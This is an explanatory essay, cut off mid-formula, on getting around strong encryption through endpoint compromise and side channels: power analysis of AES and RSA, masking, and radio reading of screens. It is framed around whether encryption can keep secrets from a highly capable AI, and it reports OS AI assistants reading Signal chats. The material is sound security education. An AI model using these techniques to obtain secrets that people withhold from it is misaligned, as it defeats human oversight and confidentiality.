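# Side-channel and endpoint attacks as ways around strong encryption

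## What encryption protects and where readable data remains

Side-channel and endpoint attacks obtain encrypted information without breaking the encryption. Encryption turns readable data (plaintext) into ciphertext, which is useless without the key, the secret value that turns it back. Because people cannot read ciphertext, every encrypted system also has places where the plaintext exists, and an attacker can target those instead. Some attackers take over an endpoint, a device at either end of an encrypted connection, where the data is readable. Others measure a side channel, a by-product of a system's operation that reveals secret data, such as time, power, radio emission or sound. Both kinds of attack matter to anyone who expects encryption to keep secrets from a highly capable AI. Such an AI could try them as well as attacking the mathematics of encryption, where AI systems have also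 begun to find weaknesses.

Strong encryption is very hard to break mathematically. *Encryption Workarounds* (Kerr and Schneier, 2018), a paper about police investigations, starts with a toy cipher that moves every letter one place along the alphabet, so that "law review" becomes "mbx sfwjfx". Anyone who learns the method can read the message. Modern ciphers follow Kerckhoffs's principle, which requires a cipher to stay secure even when everything about it except the key is public. Keys today are usually 128 or 256 bits long. A 128-bit key has 2^128 possible values, or about 3.4 × 10^38, and each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all but adds almost no work for the user. In 2018, many experts thought that large intelligence agencies could search through all 80-bit keys. A 128-bit search takes about 280 trillion times as long.

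"Strong encryption" means encryption with no publicly known feasible way to recover the plaintext without the key. Its security is computational, meaning that it holds only against attackers with limited computing power. Cryptographers have formally defined what this security includes.

Symmetric encryption uses one secret key that both parties share, so two strangers must first agree on it over a line that others can tap. Public-key encryption solves this problem with a pair of keys, one published and one private. The internet company Cloudflare describes the usual arrangement in *No, AI did not break post-quantum cryptography* (2023). One side sends its public key, the other uses that key to wrap a fresh random secret, and only the private key can unwrap it. Both sides then use the shared secret for symmetric encryption.

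In end-to-end encryption, only the endpoints hold the keys. Knodel, Celi and colleagues (2023) specify in *Definition of End-to-end Encryption* that a server that passes messages along is not an "end", and that the system loses confidentiality if the server can decrypt the content. The technique is now common. Connell and Schmidt (2025) report in *Signal Protocol and Post-Quantum Ratchets* that billions of people use the Signal protocol every day, through the Signal messaging app and other products that have adopted it. Klosowski (2026), writing for the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation in *Victory! End-to-End Encrypted RCS Comes to Apple and Android Chats*, reported that end-to-end encryption also reached RCS, the successor to SMS, in May 2026 for texts between iPhones and Android phones.

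### One message from keyboard to screen

Suppose Alice sends Bob the words "meet at six" through Signal.

While Alice types, her message is not yet encrypted. A person or camera behind her can see which keys she presses, a microphone can pick up their sound, and a radio receiver may pick up signals from the keyboard's wiring. A key logger, which records each keystroke, is a common kind of implant, meaning hardware or software secretly placed in a device to collect data or give access. Some key loggers store the keystrokes until the attacker retrieves them, and others transmit them. On a phone, the on-screen keyboard is a program that receives every letter before Signal does.

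While a user writes a message, the phone's working memory holds both the draft and the keys that will encrypt it. Whoever controls the operating system can read both. Disk encryption doesn't prevent this because, as Kerr and Schneier explain, it protects a machine only when it is switched off. Once the user unlocks the machine, the disk key stays in memory for as long as the machine runs. The passcode unlocks the key, so a 256-bit key may be protected by a six-digit code with only a million possibilities.

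**Encrypted.** Signal gives every message its own key. The specification by Perrin, Marlinspike and Schmidt (2025), *The Double Ratchet Algorithm*, describes a chain in which a one-way function turns the current chain key into two outputs:

(next chain key, message key) = KDF(current chain key)

The phone encrypts "meet at six" with the message key, then deletes that key and the old chain key. Since nobody can run the function that derives these keys backwards, an intruder who copies Alice's keys tomorrow cannot compute today's keys, a property called forward secrecy. The two phones also keep exchanging new public values and mixing the results into their chains, so an intruder who copied the keys once and then only listens will soon be unable to read new messages. Signal has since added a parallel exchange meant to resist quantum computers, and an attacker would have to break both.

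All this arithmetic happens on a physical chip, whose running time, power draw and radio emissions can vary with the bits of the key. An attacker can measure these variations.

Encryption protects a message's content in transit. The owner of the Wi-Fi network, the telephone company, the messaging service and an agency tapping a cable all get ciphertext, but they also get metadata. Knodel and colleagues list account identities, timestamps and message sizes among the details that servers may need for delivery, and say these details are often as sensitive as the content. An eavesdropper can also store the ciphertext for years in case somebody finds a weakness in the encryption.

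To decrypt the message, Bob's phone derives the same message key, recovers the plaintext and deletes the key. The message is then exposed on Bob's phone in all the ways it is on Alice's, and both phones probably keep it in their history. Forward secrecy does not protect a message still stored in readable form, or a readable backup. Perrin and colleagues warn that even after deletion, an attacker with low-level access to a phone might recover plaintext or keys. They also warn that Bob's phone keeps the unused keys for messages that never arrive, in case they turn up late, so an attacker who recorded the missing ciphertext could seize the phone and use those keys to read the messages.

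Once a message is displayed, anyone who can see Bob's screen can read it, and so possibly can someone with an antenna that receives the screen's radio emissions. Software can read it too. Apple and Google have both built AI features into their operating systems that analyse what is on the screen. In November 2026, Signal responded by adding a block on such capture, on by default, which *Signal Moves to Block AI Agents* (Klosowski, 2026) describes. It works by blocking screenshots, including the user's own (Keverenge, 2026, *Signal is blocking screenshots to prevent Gemini and Siri AI from scanning*), and users can turn it off. The Mac app has no equivalent (anoni.net community, 2026, *Signal's screenshot blocking against operating system AI assistants, and its limits*), and Alice can do little about the settings on Bob's devices. Notifications can also expose messages. *Meta Muse AI Read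 Signal Chats Through Android and Mac Permissions* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) relays a Reuters finding that Meta's assistant could read Signal messages through Android's notifications, with no connection to the Signal app.

### Four routes to the message

**Breaking the mathematics** means recovering the key or the plaintext from the ciphertext and other public information. Cryptanalysis is the study of weaknesses that make this possible. Cloudflare called direct breaks of established ciphers exceedingly rare and said that AES, the standard symmetric cipher, which dates from 1998, had "barely a scratch". This record reflects attempts up to 2023, mostly by humans.

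**Exploiting a faulty implementation** means using a mistake in the software around the encryption rather than breaking the mathematics. Kerr and Schneier describe a case from 2015, in which a researcher found that entering about fifty pages of text at the password prompt of a phone running a new version of Android would crash the lock screen and unlock the phone. Google issued a patch, which usually ends such a flaw on devices whose owners install it.

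A program can leak its key through a **side channel** even if it returns the right answer every time. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines side channels in terms of "non-functional characteristics" such as execution time and coincidental effects such as variation in power consumption. For example, if a program does an extra multiplication whenever a bit of the key is 1, someone who can measure its running time or power use precisely enough can recover the key.

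An attacker who **takes over an endpoint** lets the authorised device decrypt the data, then reads the result. The attacker may break in over the internet, install an implant or grab the machine. In 2013 two FBI agents staged a loud quarrel in a public library next to Ross Ulbricht, the suspected operator of the drug market Silk Road, and one of them took his laptop while it was open and its disk encryption no longer protected the data.

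Kerr and Schneier classify attacks differently, by what the investigator does and whether it yields a key. Their six "workarounds" are finding, guessing or compelling the key, exploiting a flaw, reading plaintext while the device is in use, and locating another plaintext copy. The four routes classify attacks by where the weakness lies, which is more useful for working out what a defender would have to fix. However, some of the six workarounds fit none of the four routes. For example, getting a court order against someone who knows the password and finding a printout in a drawer don't exploit any technical weakness.

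### Hard cases

Cloudflare's introductory example of a side channel is a gate keypad on which the paint has worn off 1, 5, 8 and 0. If the four-digit code uses each of these once, the wear cuts the possibilities from 10,000 to 24. The attacker still has to guess the order, and many side-channel attacks work similarly, with a leak that narrows the search and an attacker who tries the remaining possibilities. The keypad fits the formal definitions poorly. NIST's entry concerns measurement "while the program is executing", but the wear is visible even when nobody is using the keypad. A second NIST entry, *Side-Channel Attack*, requires a physical cryptosystem, and the gate doesn't encrypt anything. It still seems right to count the keypad, because the lock works as its maker intended and a by-product of its use reveals the secret.

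Some attackers disturb the chip instead of only measuring it, for instance by briefly lowering its voltage so that it skips a check. MITRE's *Side-Channel Attack*, from a US research organisation's catalogue of threats to spacecraft, groups both methods under one heading, as active and passive channels. The two often use similar equipment at a similar distance from the target, but only passive measurement leaves the computation unchanged.

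A stolen key is harder to classify, because any of the four routes can lead to one. The classification depends on how the thief got the key. In the Scarfo case, which reached a US court in 2001, agents with a warrant entered a suspect's home, installed a key logger and later came back for the password to an encrypted file. That was an endpoint attack. Inferring the same password from the sound of typing would have been a side-channel attack, and finding it on a Post-it note would have involved none of the four routes. The damage also depends on which key is stolen. A disk key opens the whole disk. In Signal's design, a message key opens one message, a chain key opens the later messages in that chain until the phones next refresh it, and the long-term identity key lets the thief impersonate its owner. Perrin and colleagues write that, even with Signal's recovery mechanism, a compromise of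 keys or of the device will have "a devastating effect" on future communications, because an active attacker can remain between the two parties.

A standard can also be deliberately weakened. Products that follow it are implemented correctly, but whoever planted the weakness can decrypt the data they protect. This belongs with breaking the mathematics, although the attacker did the work in advance by influencing the standard. It also exposes a problem with the definition of strong encryption, which depends on what is publicly known. It is better to classify deliberate flaws, or backdoors, by where they were inserted; Kerr and Schneier group them with accidental ones. For example, an attacker may want the "random" numbers used to make keys to be predictable. Writing that flaw into a standard corrupts the mathematics for everyone who adopts it, adding it to one vendor's code creates a faulty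 implementation, and altering the generator on Alice's phone is an endpoint attack on Alice.

AI assistants that read the screen are a borderline case of the last route. If Bob switched the feature on, nobody has taken over his phone, and the assistant is working as intended. The result for Alice is nearly the same, though, because another party now has her plaintext. According to the anoni.net report, Signal says that captured chats go into whatever database or server the assistant uses and are then beyond Signal's control. An attacker who gained access to that server could read the chats without touching either phone.

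### What each route demands of the attacker

The entries below are typical, and particular attacks depart from them in both directions.

| Route | Proximity | Prior access | Time | Risk of discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking the mathematics | None | A copy of the ciphertext | Possibly years to find a weakness, which may then work against every user | Very low, as the work happens on the attacker's own computers |
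| Exploiting a faulty implementation | Often none | A way to send data to the device, and knowledge of its software version | Long to find a flaw, short to use it, and over once the owner installs a patch | Moderate, from crashes, logs and investigators |
| Measuring a side channel | From none (timing over a network) to a probe beside the chip | Often a similar device to practise on | From a single measurement to many thousands | Low while listening, higher if someone must place equipment |
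| Taking over an endpoint | None for remote hacking, physical contact for seizure or hardware implants | A flaw, a password, a deceived user or a moment with the device | Usually continuing access while the target reads and writes | Highest over time, since an implant has to run and usually to communicate |

Listening is low-risk for the attacker partly because a receiver across the street changes nothing in the target. TechTarget's *side-channel attack*, a trade-press reference page, describes such attacks as hard to detect and often leaving no trace. However, the attacker has to be close to the target. Cloudflare considers power measurement infeasible against most targets other than smart cards and similar hardware, and adds that an attacker who can attach an oscilloscope to a server would do better to connect it to the memory bus and read the data there.

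Attackers also combine routes. When the FBI wanted to open the iPhone of one of the San Bernardino attackers, it had to get past the phone's option to erase itself after ten wrong guesses. A private company apparently found a flaw that disabled the option, reportedly for a million dollars or more, and the FBI could then guess the passcode without attacking the cipher. Schneier had described the same pattern when he worked as a consultant breaking commercial products. In *Security Pitfalls in Cryptography*, an older essay on Schneier on Security, he wrote that his firm could "almost always find attacks that bypass the algorithms altogether". Edward Snowden, the former US intelligence contractor, later made a similar remark about weak endpoints.

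### Kinds of evidence

We can know that a route around encryption exists while knowing little about how often it works, and the kinds of evidence on that question differ in what they can show. Theory can prove that a system is secure under certain assumptions, or that a given amount of leakage destroys the guarantee, but it can't establish that a particular phone meets those assumptions. A laboratory experiment can establish that a leak is real and that someone recovered a secret from it under stated conditions. How far the result applies elsewhere depends heavily on those conditions. The experiment behind Cloudflare's article used a small test board with its processor slowed to 24 megahertz, which is somewhat comparable to a smart card but very unlike a phone or a server.

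Government documents show what well-funded agencies built, bought or worried about. They are usually old by the time the public can read them, and a censor or leaker has chosen which ones to release. Documented attacks are the best evidence that a method works against real people trying to keep a secret, but they include only attacks that somebody noticed. This bias is strongest for side channels. A shortage of known cases could mean that attackers prefer easier methods or that passive listening leaves no trace, and case records alone are not enough to tell which.

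Tests of AI systems measure what a particular model did with particular tools and a particular budget. A success proves that the capability exists, but a failure is weaker evidence and soon becomes outdated, because the next model or better tools may succeed. AI results in cryptanalysis are easier to judge because others can check a proof or run an attack, though a result about one mathematical problem may not apply to the ciphers people use. Expert threat models cover scenarios that no test has tried, such as an AI that combines several methods of attack against a defender who is expecting it. These models are arguments, so their value depends on whether their assumptions about the attacker's access, skill and patience are right.

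## Theory of what a security proof covers and what leakage undoes

Cryptographers define the security of encryption with a game between an attacker and a challenger who holds the key. The standard version, chosen-plaintext indistinguishability, has four steps:

1. The challenger picks a random key and keeps it secret.
2. The attacker submits any messages, and the challenger returns their encryptions.
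3. The attacker submits two messages of equal length. The challenger tosses a coin to choose one of them and returns its encryption.
4. The attacker may ask for more encryptions, then guesses which message the challenger chose.

Blind guessing wins half the time, so the attacker's advantage measures how much better than that the attacker can do:

advantage = 2 × |Pr[correct guess] − 1/2|

The advantage is 0 for an attacker who guesses at random and 1 for one who is always right. A method is secure in this sense if every attacker with a feasible amount of computing power has a negligible advantage. For example, an attacker who can try only 2^80 of the 2^128 possible keys has a negligible advantage of about 2^−48.

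This standard is demanding because the attacker picks both messages, such as "yes." and "no..", and still must not be able to tell which one the ciphertext contains. A method that always turns the same plaintext into the same ciphertext fails, because the attacker can request an encryption of each message in step 2 and compare the results with the ciphertext. Ciphertext usually reveals the length of the plaintext, so the game requires messages of equal length and does not test whether length is hidden.

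The attacker in this game sees only the messages that go in and the ciphertexts that come out. Stronger versions also let the attacker request decryptions, which are outputs too. In neither case can the attacker measure the equipment's timing, electromagnetic emissions or power use. *Introduction to differential power analysis* (Kocher, Jaffe and colleagues, 2011) describes this as the traditional assumption of cryptographic design, that equipment handling a secret exposes nothing beyond the specified inputs and outputs.

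### Proofs by reduction

For practical ciphers, cryptographers prove security by reduction: they show that anyone who wins the game could also solve some problem that they believe to be infeasible. Take AES in counter mode, which encrypts the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on with AES and combines the results with the plaintext by XOR (written ⊕), an operation that flips each plaintext bit wherever the other input has a 1. Suppose a program A wins the game against this method. We can use A to build a program B that distinguishes AES under an unknown key from a truly random function. B plays the challenger, encrypts A's messages with whichever function it has, and watches whether A wins. With a random function, the ciphertext contains no information about the coin, so A wins half the time. If A does better with AES, B has a way of telling the two apart, and the arithmetic gives

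A's advantage ≤ 2 × B's advantage

Counter mode is secure if nobody can feasibly distinguish AES from a random function. Nobody has proved this assumption for AES, and a proof that functions of this kind exist at all would imply that P ≠ NP. Public-key methods rest on other assumptions, such as that factoring large numbers or solving certain lattice problems is hard. The main evidence for all these assumptions is that skilled people have tried to refute them and failed. AI systems are now adding to that record and in places revising it.

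Leakage causes a different problem for the proof, which works because B can supply everything A needs. If A also needs recordings of the power a chip draws while using the key, B can't produce them, since it has neither the chip nor the key. A could then succeed even if AES were perfectly indistinguishable from random. The theorem would still be true, but it would not apply to this attacker.

### The one-time pad

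The one-time pad needs no hardness assumption. Alice and Bob share a random key as long as the message, XOR the two together, and never use that key again. At eight bits per character, "meet at six" takes 88 bits. An eavesdropper with unlimited computing power could try all 2^88 keys, but would obtain every possible eleven-character text, including "run at noon", each from exactly one key. Since all the keys are equally likely, the ciphertext gives no reason to prefer one text over another:

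Pr[message = m, given ciphertext c] = Pr[message = m]

Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s that a message encrypted with a one-time pad stays secret from anyone who has only the ciphertext, and no advance in computing or mathematics can change that. The proof doesn't cover an attacker who sees the key or the plaintext. Someone who learns ten bits of the key learns the ten matching bits of the message, and someone who photographs the recipient's screen doesn't need the ciphertext. The pad also makes the endpoints harder to protect in one respect, because both must store a secret key as long as all the messages they will ever send. But it uses each key bit only once, and many of the side-channel attacks described below depend on measuring the same key hundreds or thousands of times.

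### Square-and-multiply

Sometimes a single measurement is enough. To decrypt or sign with RSA, a widely used public-key method, a device raises a number x to a secret exponent and keeps the remainder after dividing by a public number n. The exponent may be thousands of bits long, so the device can't multiply by x that many times. Instead it goes through the exponent bit by bit, squares the running value at every bit, and multiplies by x only if the bit is 1. With the exponent 11, which is 1011 in binary, and a running value that starts at 1, the steps are:

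| Bit | Operations | Running value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | square, multiply | x |
| 0 | square | x^2 |
| 1 | square, multiply | x^5 |
| 1 | square, multiply | x^11 |

Anyone who can tell squarings from multiplications can read off the exponent. Kocher and colleagues show a power trace, measurements of a device's power draw over time, in which multiplications appear as taller peaks. A short peak followed by a tall one is a 1 bit, and a short peak alone is a 0 bit. The attacker doesn't have to factor n or guess anything, and doubling the key length only doubles the reading time.

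An attacker who can measure only the total running time learns less. As Cloudflare points out, that time reveals only how many 1s the exponent contains. A programmer can remove this leak by doing the multiplication at every bit and using arithmetic to discard the unwanted results. The old and new programs return the same output for every input, so they are indistinguishable in the security game and any proof about RSA applies equally to both. Even the new program leaks a little through its power use, because circuits draw more power when more of their gates switch. In Cloudflare's example, adding 64 to 127 takes more energy than adding 64 to 64.

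A leak of one bit per operation can also be enough to recover the key if the attacker chooses the inputs. Kocher and colleagues describe an RSA device whose power trace had a bump only when the decrypted number was larger than q, one of the two secret primes whose product is n. An attacker can choose each message to halve the range of possible values for q. For a 512-bit prime this takes about 512 messages, and dividing n by q then gives the other prime.

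### AES one byte at a time

AES-128 has a key of 16 bytes and encrypts 16 bytes of plaintext at a time. In the first of its ten rounds, it XORs each plaintext byte x with one key byte k and looks up the result in a fixed public table called the S-box:

v = S[x ⊕ k]

Later steps mix the bytes, so every byte of ciphertext depends on the whole key. An attacker who sees only ciphertext therefore has to guess the whole key at once, because a guess with fifteen bytes right and one wrong produces output that looks as random as a completely wrong guess. The possibilities for the 16 bytes multiply, giving 256^16 = 2^128 possible keys.

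The chip still has to compute v along the way, and the power it draws at that moment depends slightly on v. This lets the attacker test one key byte without knowing the others. The possibilities for each byte now add up instead of multiplying, and *Leverage the Average* (2022) gives the resulting search space as 16 × 2^8, or 4,096 guesses. That is smaller by a factor of about 8 × 10^34. A laptop can test that many guesses very quickly, so the attacker is limited by the supply of good measurements of the device rather than by computing power. Faster computers therefore help little, and it helps more to get close to the target or extract more information from each measurement.

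*Differential Power Analysis*, by Kocher, Jaffe and Jun, introduced the original form of the attack, which sorts power traces by a single predicted bit. The 2011 paper illustrates it with 4,000 traces from a smart card. During the first S-box lookup, the power reading averaged 116.9 units when the last bit of v was 1 and 121.9 when it was 0. Individual readings varied by about 10 units either way, so one reading reveals little about the bit, but the averages of many readings differ clearly. An attacker who doesn't know the key sorts the traces once for each guess at k. The right guess separates the two groups correctly, so their averages differ. A wrong guess sorts the traces more or less at random, so the difference shrinks towards zero as traces accumulate. The attacker can reuse the same traces for all 16 bytes. Against a different chip, Kocher and colleagues recovered a complete AES-128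 key using only the power measurements and ciphertexts from 65,536 encryptions. This took 125 seconds, including measurement time.

### Correlation power analysis

Sorting by one bit ignores the other seven bits of v. Brier, Clavier and Olivier, in *Correlation Power Analysis with a Leakage Model*, proposed using all of them. They model the power draw as

power = a × (number of bits that flip) + b

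where a is a constant and b covers everything else, including noise. If the wires carrying v start at zero, the number of bits that flip is the number of 1s in v. The attacker predicts this number for every guess and every encryption, calculates how closely the predictions track the measured power, and keeps the guess with the highest correlation.

Buček and Novotný (2014), in *Introduction to Differential Power Analysis With Correlation Coefficients*, work through the method on an unprotected microcontroller. They had the chip encrypt 500 random blocks and, for each block, kept 50,000 power readings from when they expected the first round. For each of the 256 possible values of the first key byte, they calculated 500 predictions and correlated them with the readings at each of the 50,000 moments. The value 18 gave the highest correlation. They had not known in advance when the chip would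 handle v, but the timing of this highest correlation showed it.

Two blocks show why 18 stands out. If the key byte is 18, a plaintext byte of 64 gives v = 0, which has no 1s, and a plaintext byte of 111 gives v = 255, which has eight, so the two power readings should be as far apart as possible. The guess 19 differs from 18 in only one bit, but it predicts six 1s for the first block and one for the second, nearly the reverse. Brier and colleagues calculate that without the S-box, a guess with one wrong bit out of eight would keep three-quarters of the correct guess's correlation. Designers made the S-box highly irregular so that the cipher would resist mathematical attack, and the same irregularity makes wrong guesses easier to reject in a power attack.

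The method can work with very few traces. Brier and colleagues used 40 traces to find all eight parts of the first-round key on an unprotected 8-bit chip running DES, an older cipher. The correct guesses had correlations of 87 to 92 per cent, compared with 67 to 77 per cent for the best wrong guesses.

Researchers disagree about how widely the bit-flip model applies. Experience with a large set of smart card chips convinced Brier and colleagues that the model is valid. Kocher and colleagues consider it a reasonable approximation for software on some 8-bit microcontrollers and a worse one for larger chips. They add that if an attack using the model finds nothing, the chip may leak very little or the model may be wrong. Sorting by a single bit requires fewer assumptions, but Brier and colleagues show that it can mislead. For one bit in DES, a particular wrong key guess predicts the bit correctly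 in 56 of 64 cases. Kocher and colleagues reply that these false signals follow a known pattern, which can help confirm the right key. The disagreement matters more to attackers choosing a method than to defenders, since an attacker can try both methods on the same recordings.

### How many measurements an attack needs

Suppose the right guess has a true correlation of ρ with the measured power, and that wrong guesses have a true correlation near zero. An estimate from N measurements is off by about 1/√N through chance alone. With 256 candidates, the luckiest wrong guess will typically reach about three times that. The right guess therefore stands out reliably once ρ is about four times the chance error, or ρ ≈ 4/√N. Rearranging gives

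N ≈ 16/ρ²

A correlation of 0.1 requires about 1,600 measurements, and 0.01 requires about 160,000. The smart card readings above correspond to a correlation of about 0.23 for the single bit, so roughly 290 traces should have been enough, far fewer than the 4,000 in the illustration. The constant depends partly on whether the attacker knows when the chip handles v. An attacker who doesn't know has to search many moments, which gives wrong guesses more chances to look correct by chance. Buček and Novotný estimate that about 30 of their 500 traces would have been enough if they had known the moment.

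Noise makes the attack more expensive by lowering ρ. In Brier and colleagues' model,

ρ = 1/√(1 + noise variance/signal variance)

so for a weak signal, ρ² is roughly the ratio of signal variance to noise variance. Doubling the amplitude of the noise quadruples its variance, and the attacker needs four times as many traces. Kocher and colleagues give the general rule that cutting the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of k multiplies the traces by k². *Attacking Masked Cryptographic Implementations* (2021) reaches an equivalent result, with the ratio defined by variances: doubling the number of traces is worth as much as doubling the signal-to-noise ratio. An incomplete prediction has a similar effect to noise. An attacker who can predict only 8 of the 32 bits that a processor handles together gets half the correlation, and again needs four times the traces.

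Engineers measure resistance by the number of traces needed to extract the secret. The survey *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* (2025) calls this number "measurement to disclosure". In *Hardware Countermeasures against DPA*, Mangard (2004) developed a way to calculate how countermeasures change this number, so that designers can compare them before building a chip.

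Noise alone can't provide the kind of security a long key does. A designer would have to reduce ρ to below about four trillionths to force an attacker to collect 2^80 traces. Random delays are weaker still. Kocher and colleagues estimate that making the critical moment k times harder to predict increases the number of traces only about k times, because the attacker also has more places to look in each trace.

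### Security games that include leakage

Theorists have responded by adding leakage to the security game. The attacker receives some information about the internal computation as well as the usual inputs and outputs, and the designer must prove that the attacker's advantage is still negligible. This information has to be limited, because otherwise the attacker could ask for the key. The main models differ in the limit they impose.

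In the **bounded-leakage model**, the attacker may learn any function of the secret, as long as the total leakage stays below a set number of bits. Kocher and colleagues give the example of a device that performs ten transactions with a 256-bit key and then destroys the key. If the designer wants 192 bits of security at the end, the device can leak at most 64 bits in total, or 6.4 bits per transaction. If it performs 65,536 transactions with the same key, the limit falls to about a thousandth of a bit per transaction, which they consider too small to be realistic or to verify.

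Replacing the key regularly limits how much leaked information an attacker can gather about any one key. If the device passes its key through a one-way function after each transaction, partial information about the old key is of little use against the new one. Signal's chain of message keys has the same structure and should likewise limit how many measurements an attacker can take of each key, although its main purpose is forward secrecy. Kocher and colleagues write that conventional designs can be easy to break when they leak a billionth of a bit per operation, whereas designs that regularly replace the key can remain secure at more than ten bits per operation. This seems to be the strongest theoretical answer to side channels, but it works only where both parties can keep changing keys in step.

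The **probing model** lets the attacker read the exact values of up to t intermediate results, as if by placing t needles on the chip's wires. A designer proves security with a simulator, a program that generates values with the same probabilities as the probed ones without using the secret. If a simulator exists, the attacker could have produced the values alone and has learned nothing from the probes. The simulator also repairs the failed reduction described earlier, because program B can use it to supply the leakage that program A needs.

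Real equipment usually gives blurred information about everything at once rather than exact readings of a few wires. The **noisy-leakage model** represents this by letting the attacker see every intermediate value with noise added. Theorists have proved that a circuit that is secure against enough exact probes is also secure in this model, provided that the leakage is noisy enough.

### Masking

Masking is the main technique for meeting these definitions. To mask a secret byte x, the chip generates a random byte r and stores two shares, r and x ⊕ r. This is a one-time pad with r as the key. Either share alone is uniformly random, so an attacker who learns only one learns nothing about x. With d + 1 shares, any d of them are jointly random, and *Rosita++* (2021) cites a proof that such an implementation is secure against d probes. *Formal Verification of Probing Security via Conditional Independence*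 (2026) uses the resemblance to the one-time pad to check masked programs by formal logic. It expresses the guarantees of both the one-time pad and masking as statements about which values are independent of which.

The chip has to compute on the shares without recombining them. XOR is easy, because the chip can process each share separately. For the S-box, Kocher and colleagues describe building a new table for each pair of random bytes r and s:

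S′[i] = S[i ⊕ r] ⊕ s

Looking up x ⊕ r in this table gives S[x] ⊕ s, the correct result with a new mask, and x itself never appears. In a common approach for more shares, the work for such steps grows roughly with the square of the number of shares.

An attacker can still combine measurements of several shares. For example, a chip might split a secret bit into two shares and process them simultaneously. If the secret is 0, the shares match, so together they contain either no 1s or two. If the secret is 1, they contain exactly one. The average number of 1s is the same in both cases, so sorting the traces as before reveals nothing. But the spread differs, so the attacker can subtract the average from each reading, square the result, and run the usual attack.

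The price of combining shares is that the noise multiplies too. If each share has a correlation of ρ with its own measurement, and the noise is independent, then the product of the measurements for s shares has a correlation of only ρ^s with the secret. Putting this into the earlier formula gives N ≈ 16/ρ^(2s), which grows exponentially with the number of shares:

| Shares | Traces needed if ρ = 0.9 | If ρ = 0.1 | If ρ = 0.01 |
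|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no masking) | 20 | 1,600 | 160,000 |
| 2 | 24 | 160,000 | 1.6 billion |
| 3 | 30 | 16 million | 16 trillion |
| 4 | 37 | 1.6 billion | 160 quadrillion |

These rough figures for a single bit show that masking depends heavily on noise. Four shares add little to the attacker's work on a chip with little noise, but on a noisy chip each extra share multiplies that work by a hundred or more.

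The table describes one way of combining the shares, and a better one might exist. *Maximal Leakage of Masked Implementations Using Mrs. Gerber's Lemma for Min-Entropy* (Béguinot, Liu and colleagues, 2023) derives limits on the success of any side-channel attack, for any number of shares. These limits apply even to analysis methods that nobody has invented yet, including any that an AI might devise, but only if the leakage from each share is as noisy as the designer believes.

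### Why the conditions need measurement

How noisy a chip is and whether its shares leak independently depend on the hardware, and independence can fail even when the program is correct. Suppose the secret byte x is 00000111 and the mask r is 10110010, so the other share is 10110101. If the processor overwrites one share with the other in the same register, three bits flip, which is also the number of 1s in x. The two numbers are equal for every possible mask, as Buček and Novotný warn. A chip whose power draw depends on the number of flipped bits will then leak information about x as if there were no masking.

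A compiler can cause this by reusing a register, even when the source code is correct. Hardware has a similar problem with glitches, which are brief false signals that occur when inputs reach a circuit at slightly different times. A glitch can depend on several shares at once. *Rosita++* cites research showing that overwriting can halve the order of the attack needed, which is roughly the number of shares the attacker has to combine. In the table's middle column, going from four shares to two reduces the number of traces needed from 1.6 billion to 160,000.

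Testing has limits too. The chip-technology company Rambus (2015) describes a simple evaluation in which a laboratory attacks the product and passes it if it can't extract the keys. Rambus also says that most devices are too complex for anyone to model their leakage completely. The 1/ρ² rule applies to testers as much as to attackers. A laboratory that takes a million traces will probably miss a correlation below about 0.004, which an attacker with 100 million traces could use. For a well-masked chip, the laboratory can't realistically collect enough traces to confirm the claimed security directly, so it has to measure how much each share leaks and extrapolate, assuming that the shares are independent. Cloudflare assumes that masked implementations leak and regards the difficulty of carrying out the attack as the real question.

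Masking splits a secret into shares, and Cloudflare notes that the points where a chip splits the secret or recombines the shares are especially vulnerable. A designer can keep a key's shares apart throughout the computation. The plaintext is harder to protect, because Bob's phone has to recombine "meet at six" before he can read it, and the signals that drive the screen then carry the message unmasked.

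## Experiments that read screens from radio emissions

While "meet at six" is on Bob's screen, his computer sends the picture of those words to the display, usually 60 times a second, as rapidly changing voltages on a cable. Changing currents emit radio waves, and a wire emits them efficiently when its length is a sizeable fraction of the wavelength. At 350 MHz the wavelength is about 86 centimetres, so a video cable makes a fairly good antenna. Engineers call these waves compromising emanations because they carry information about the picture. Reconstructing the picture from them is commonly called van Eck phreaking, after the researcher who demonstrated it publicly in 1985, or a TEMPEST attack, after the US government's codename for a problem that militaries had worked on for decades.

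### Why the picture repeats across the radio spectrum

VGA, an older analogue connection, represents each colour by a voltage between 0 and 0.7 volts that changes from pixel to pixel. The computer sends the pixels line by line, with some blank pixels in every line and some blank lines in every frame. A 1280×720 picture takes up 1650 pixels per line and 750 lines per frame once these are included. At 60 frames a second, that makes

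1650 × 750 × 60 = 74.25 million pixels a second

Each pixel lasts about 13.5 billionths of a second. If a line alternates between black and white pixels, the voltage completes a cycle every two pixels, at 37.125 MHz. Because the voltage jumps between levels instead of gliding, the signal also contains odd multiples of that frequency, such as 111.375 and 185.625 MHz. These lie exactly 37.125 MHz above 74.25 and 148.5 MHz, so they are the same pattern shifted up by one and two times the pixel rate. The same thing happens to any picture:

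spectrum of the signal = spectrum of one pixel's pulse × spectrum of the pixel sequence

The second factor repeats every 74.25 MHz, so a copy of the picture appears around each multiple, or harmonic, of the pixel rate. The first factor makes some copies stronger than others.

A screen's signal appears in copies at different radio frequencies, and an eavesdropper needs only one of them. Kuhn (2004), in *Electromagnetic Eavesdropping Risks of Flat-Panel Displays*, explains that any band at least half as wide as the pixel rate is enough, so the attacker can choose one with little interference. The strongest signal from one of his targets overlapped with local broadcasts in Cambridge, so he used a copy near 350 MHz instead.

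HDMI, a digital connection, sends each bit as opposite voltages on a pair of wires, whose fields should cancel. Fernández, Martínez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep-TEMPEST*, show why some signal escapes anyway. If one wire lags the other by a tiny delay d, then apart from a constant voltage the two add up to

leak(t) = s(t) − s(t − d)

where s is the bit signal. The sum is zero while the bit stays the same and produces a brief pulse whenever it changes. According to *TEMPEST-LoRa* (2025), VGA radiates more strongly at low frequencies, while HDMI spreads its emissions more evenly between 10 and 1,000 MHz.

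### Timing and averaging

Most recent experiments use a software-defined radio, a general-purpose receiver that turns a chosen band of radio waves into a stream of numbers and leaves the rest to a computer. Nothing in the stream marks where a line or frame begins. But the picture repeats, so the attacker can compare the recording with a delayed copy of itself and look for the delay τ at which the two match best:

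R(τ) = Σ x[n] · x*[n − τ]

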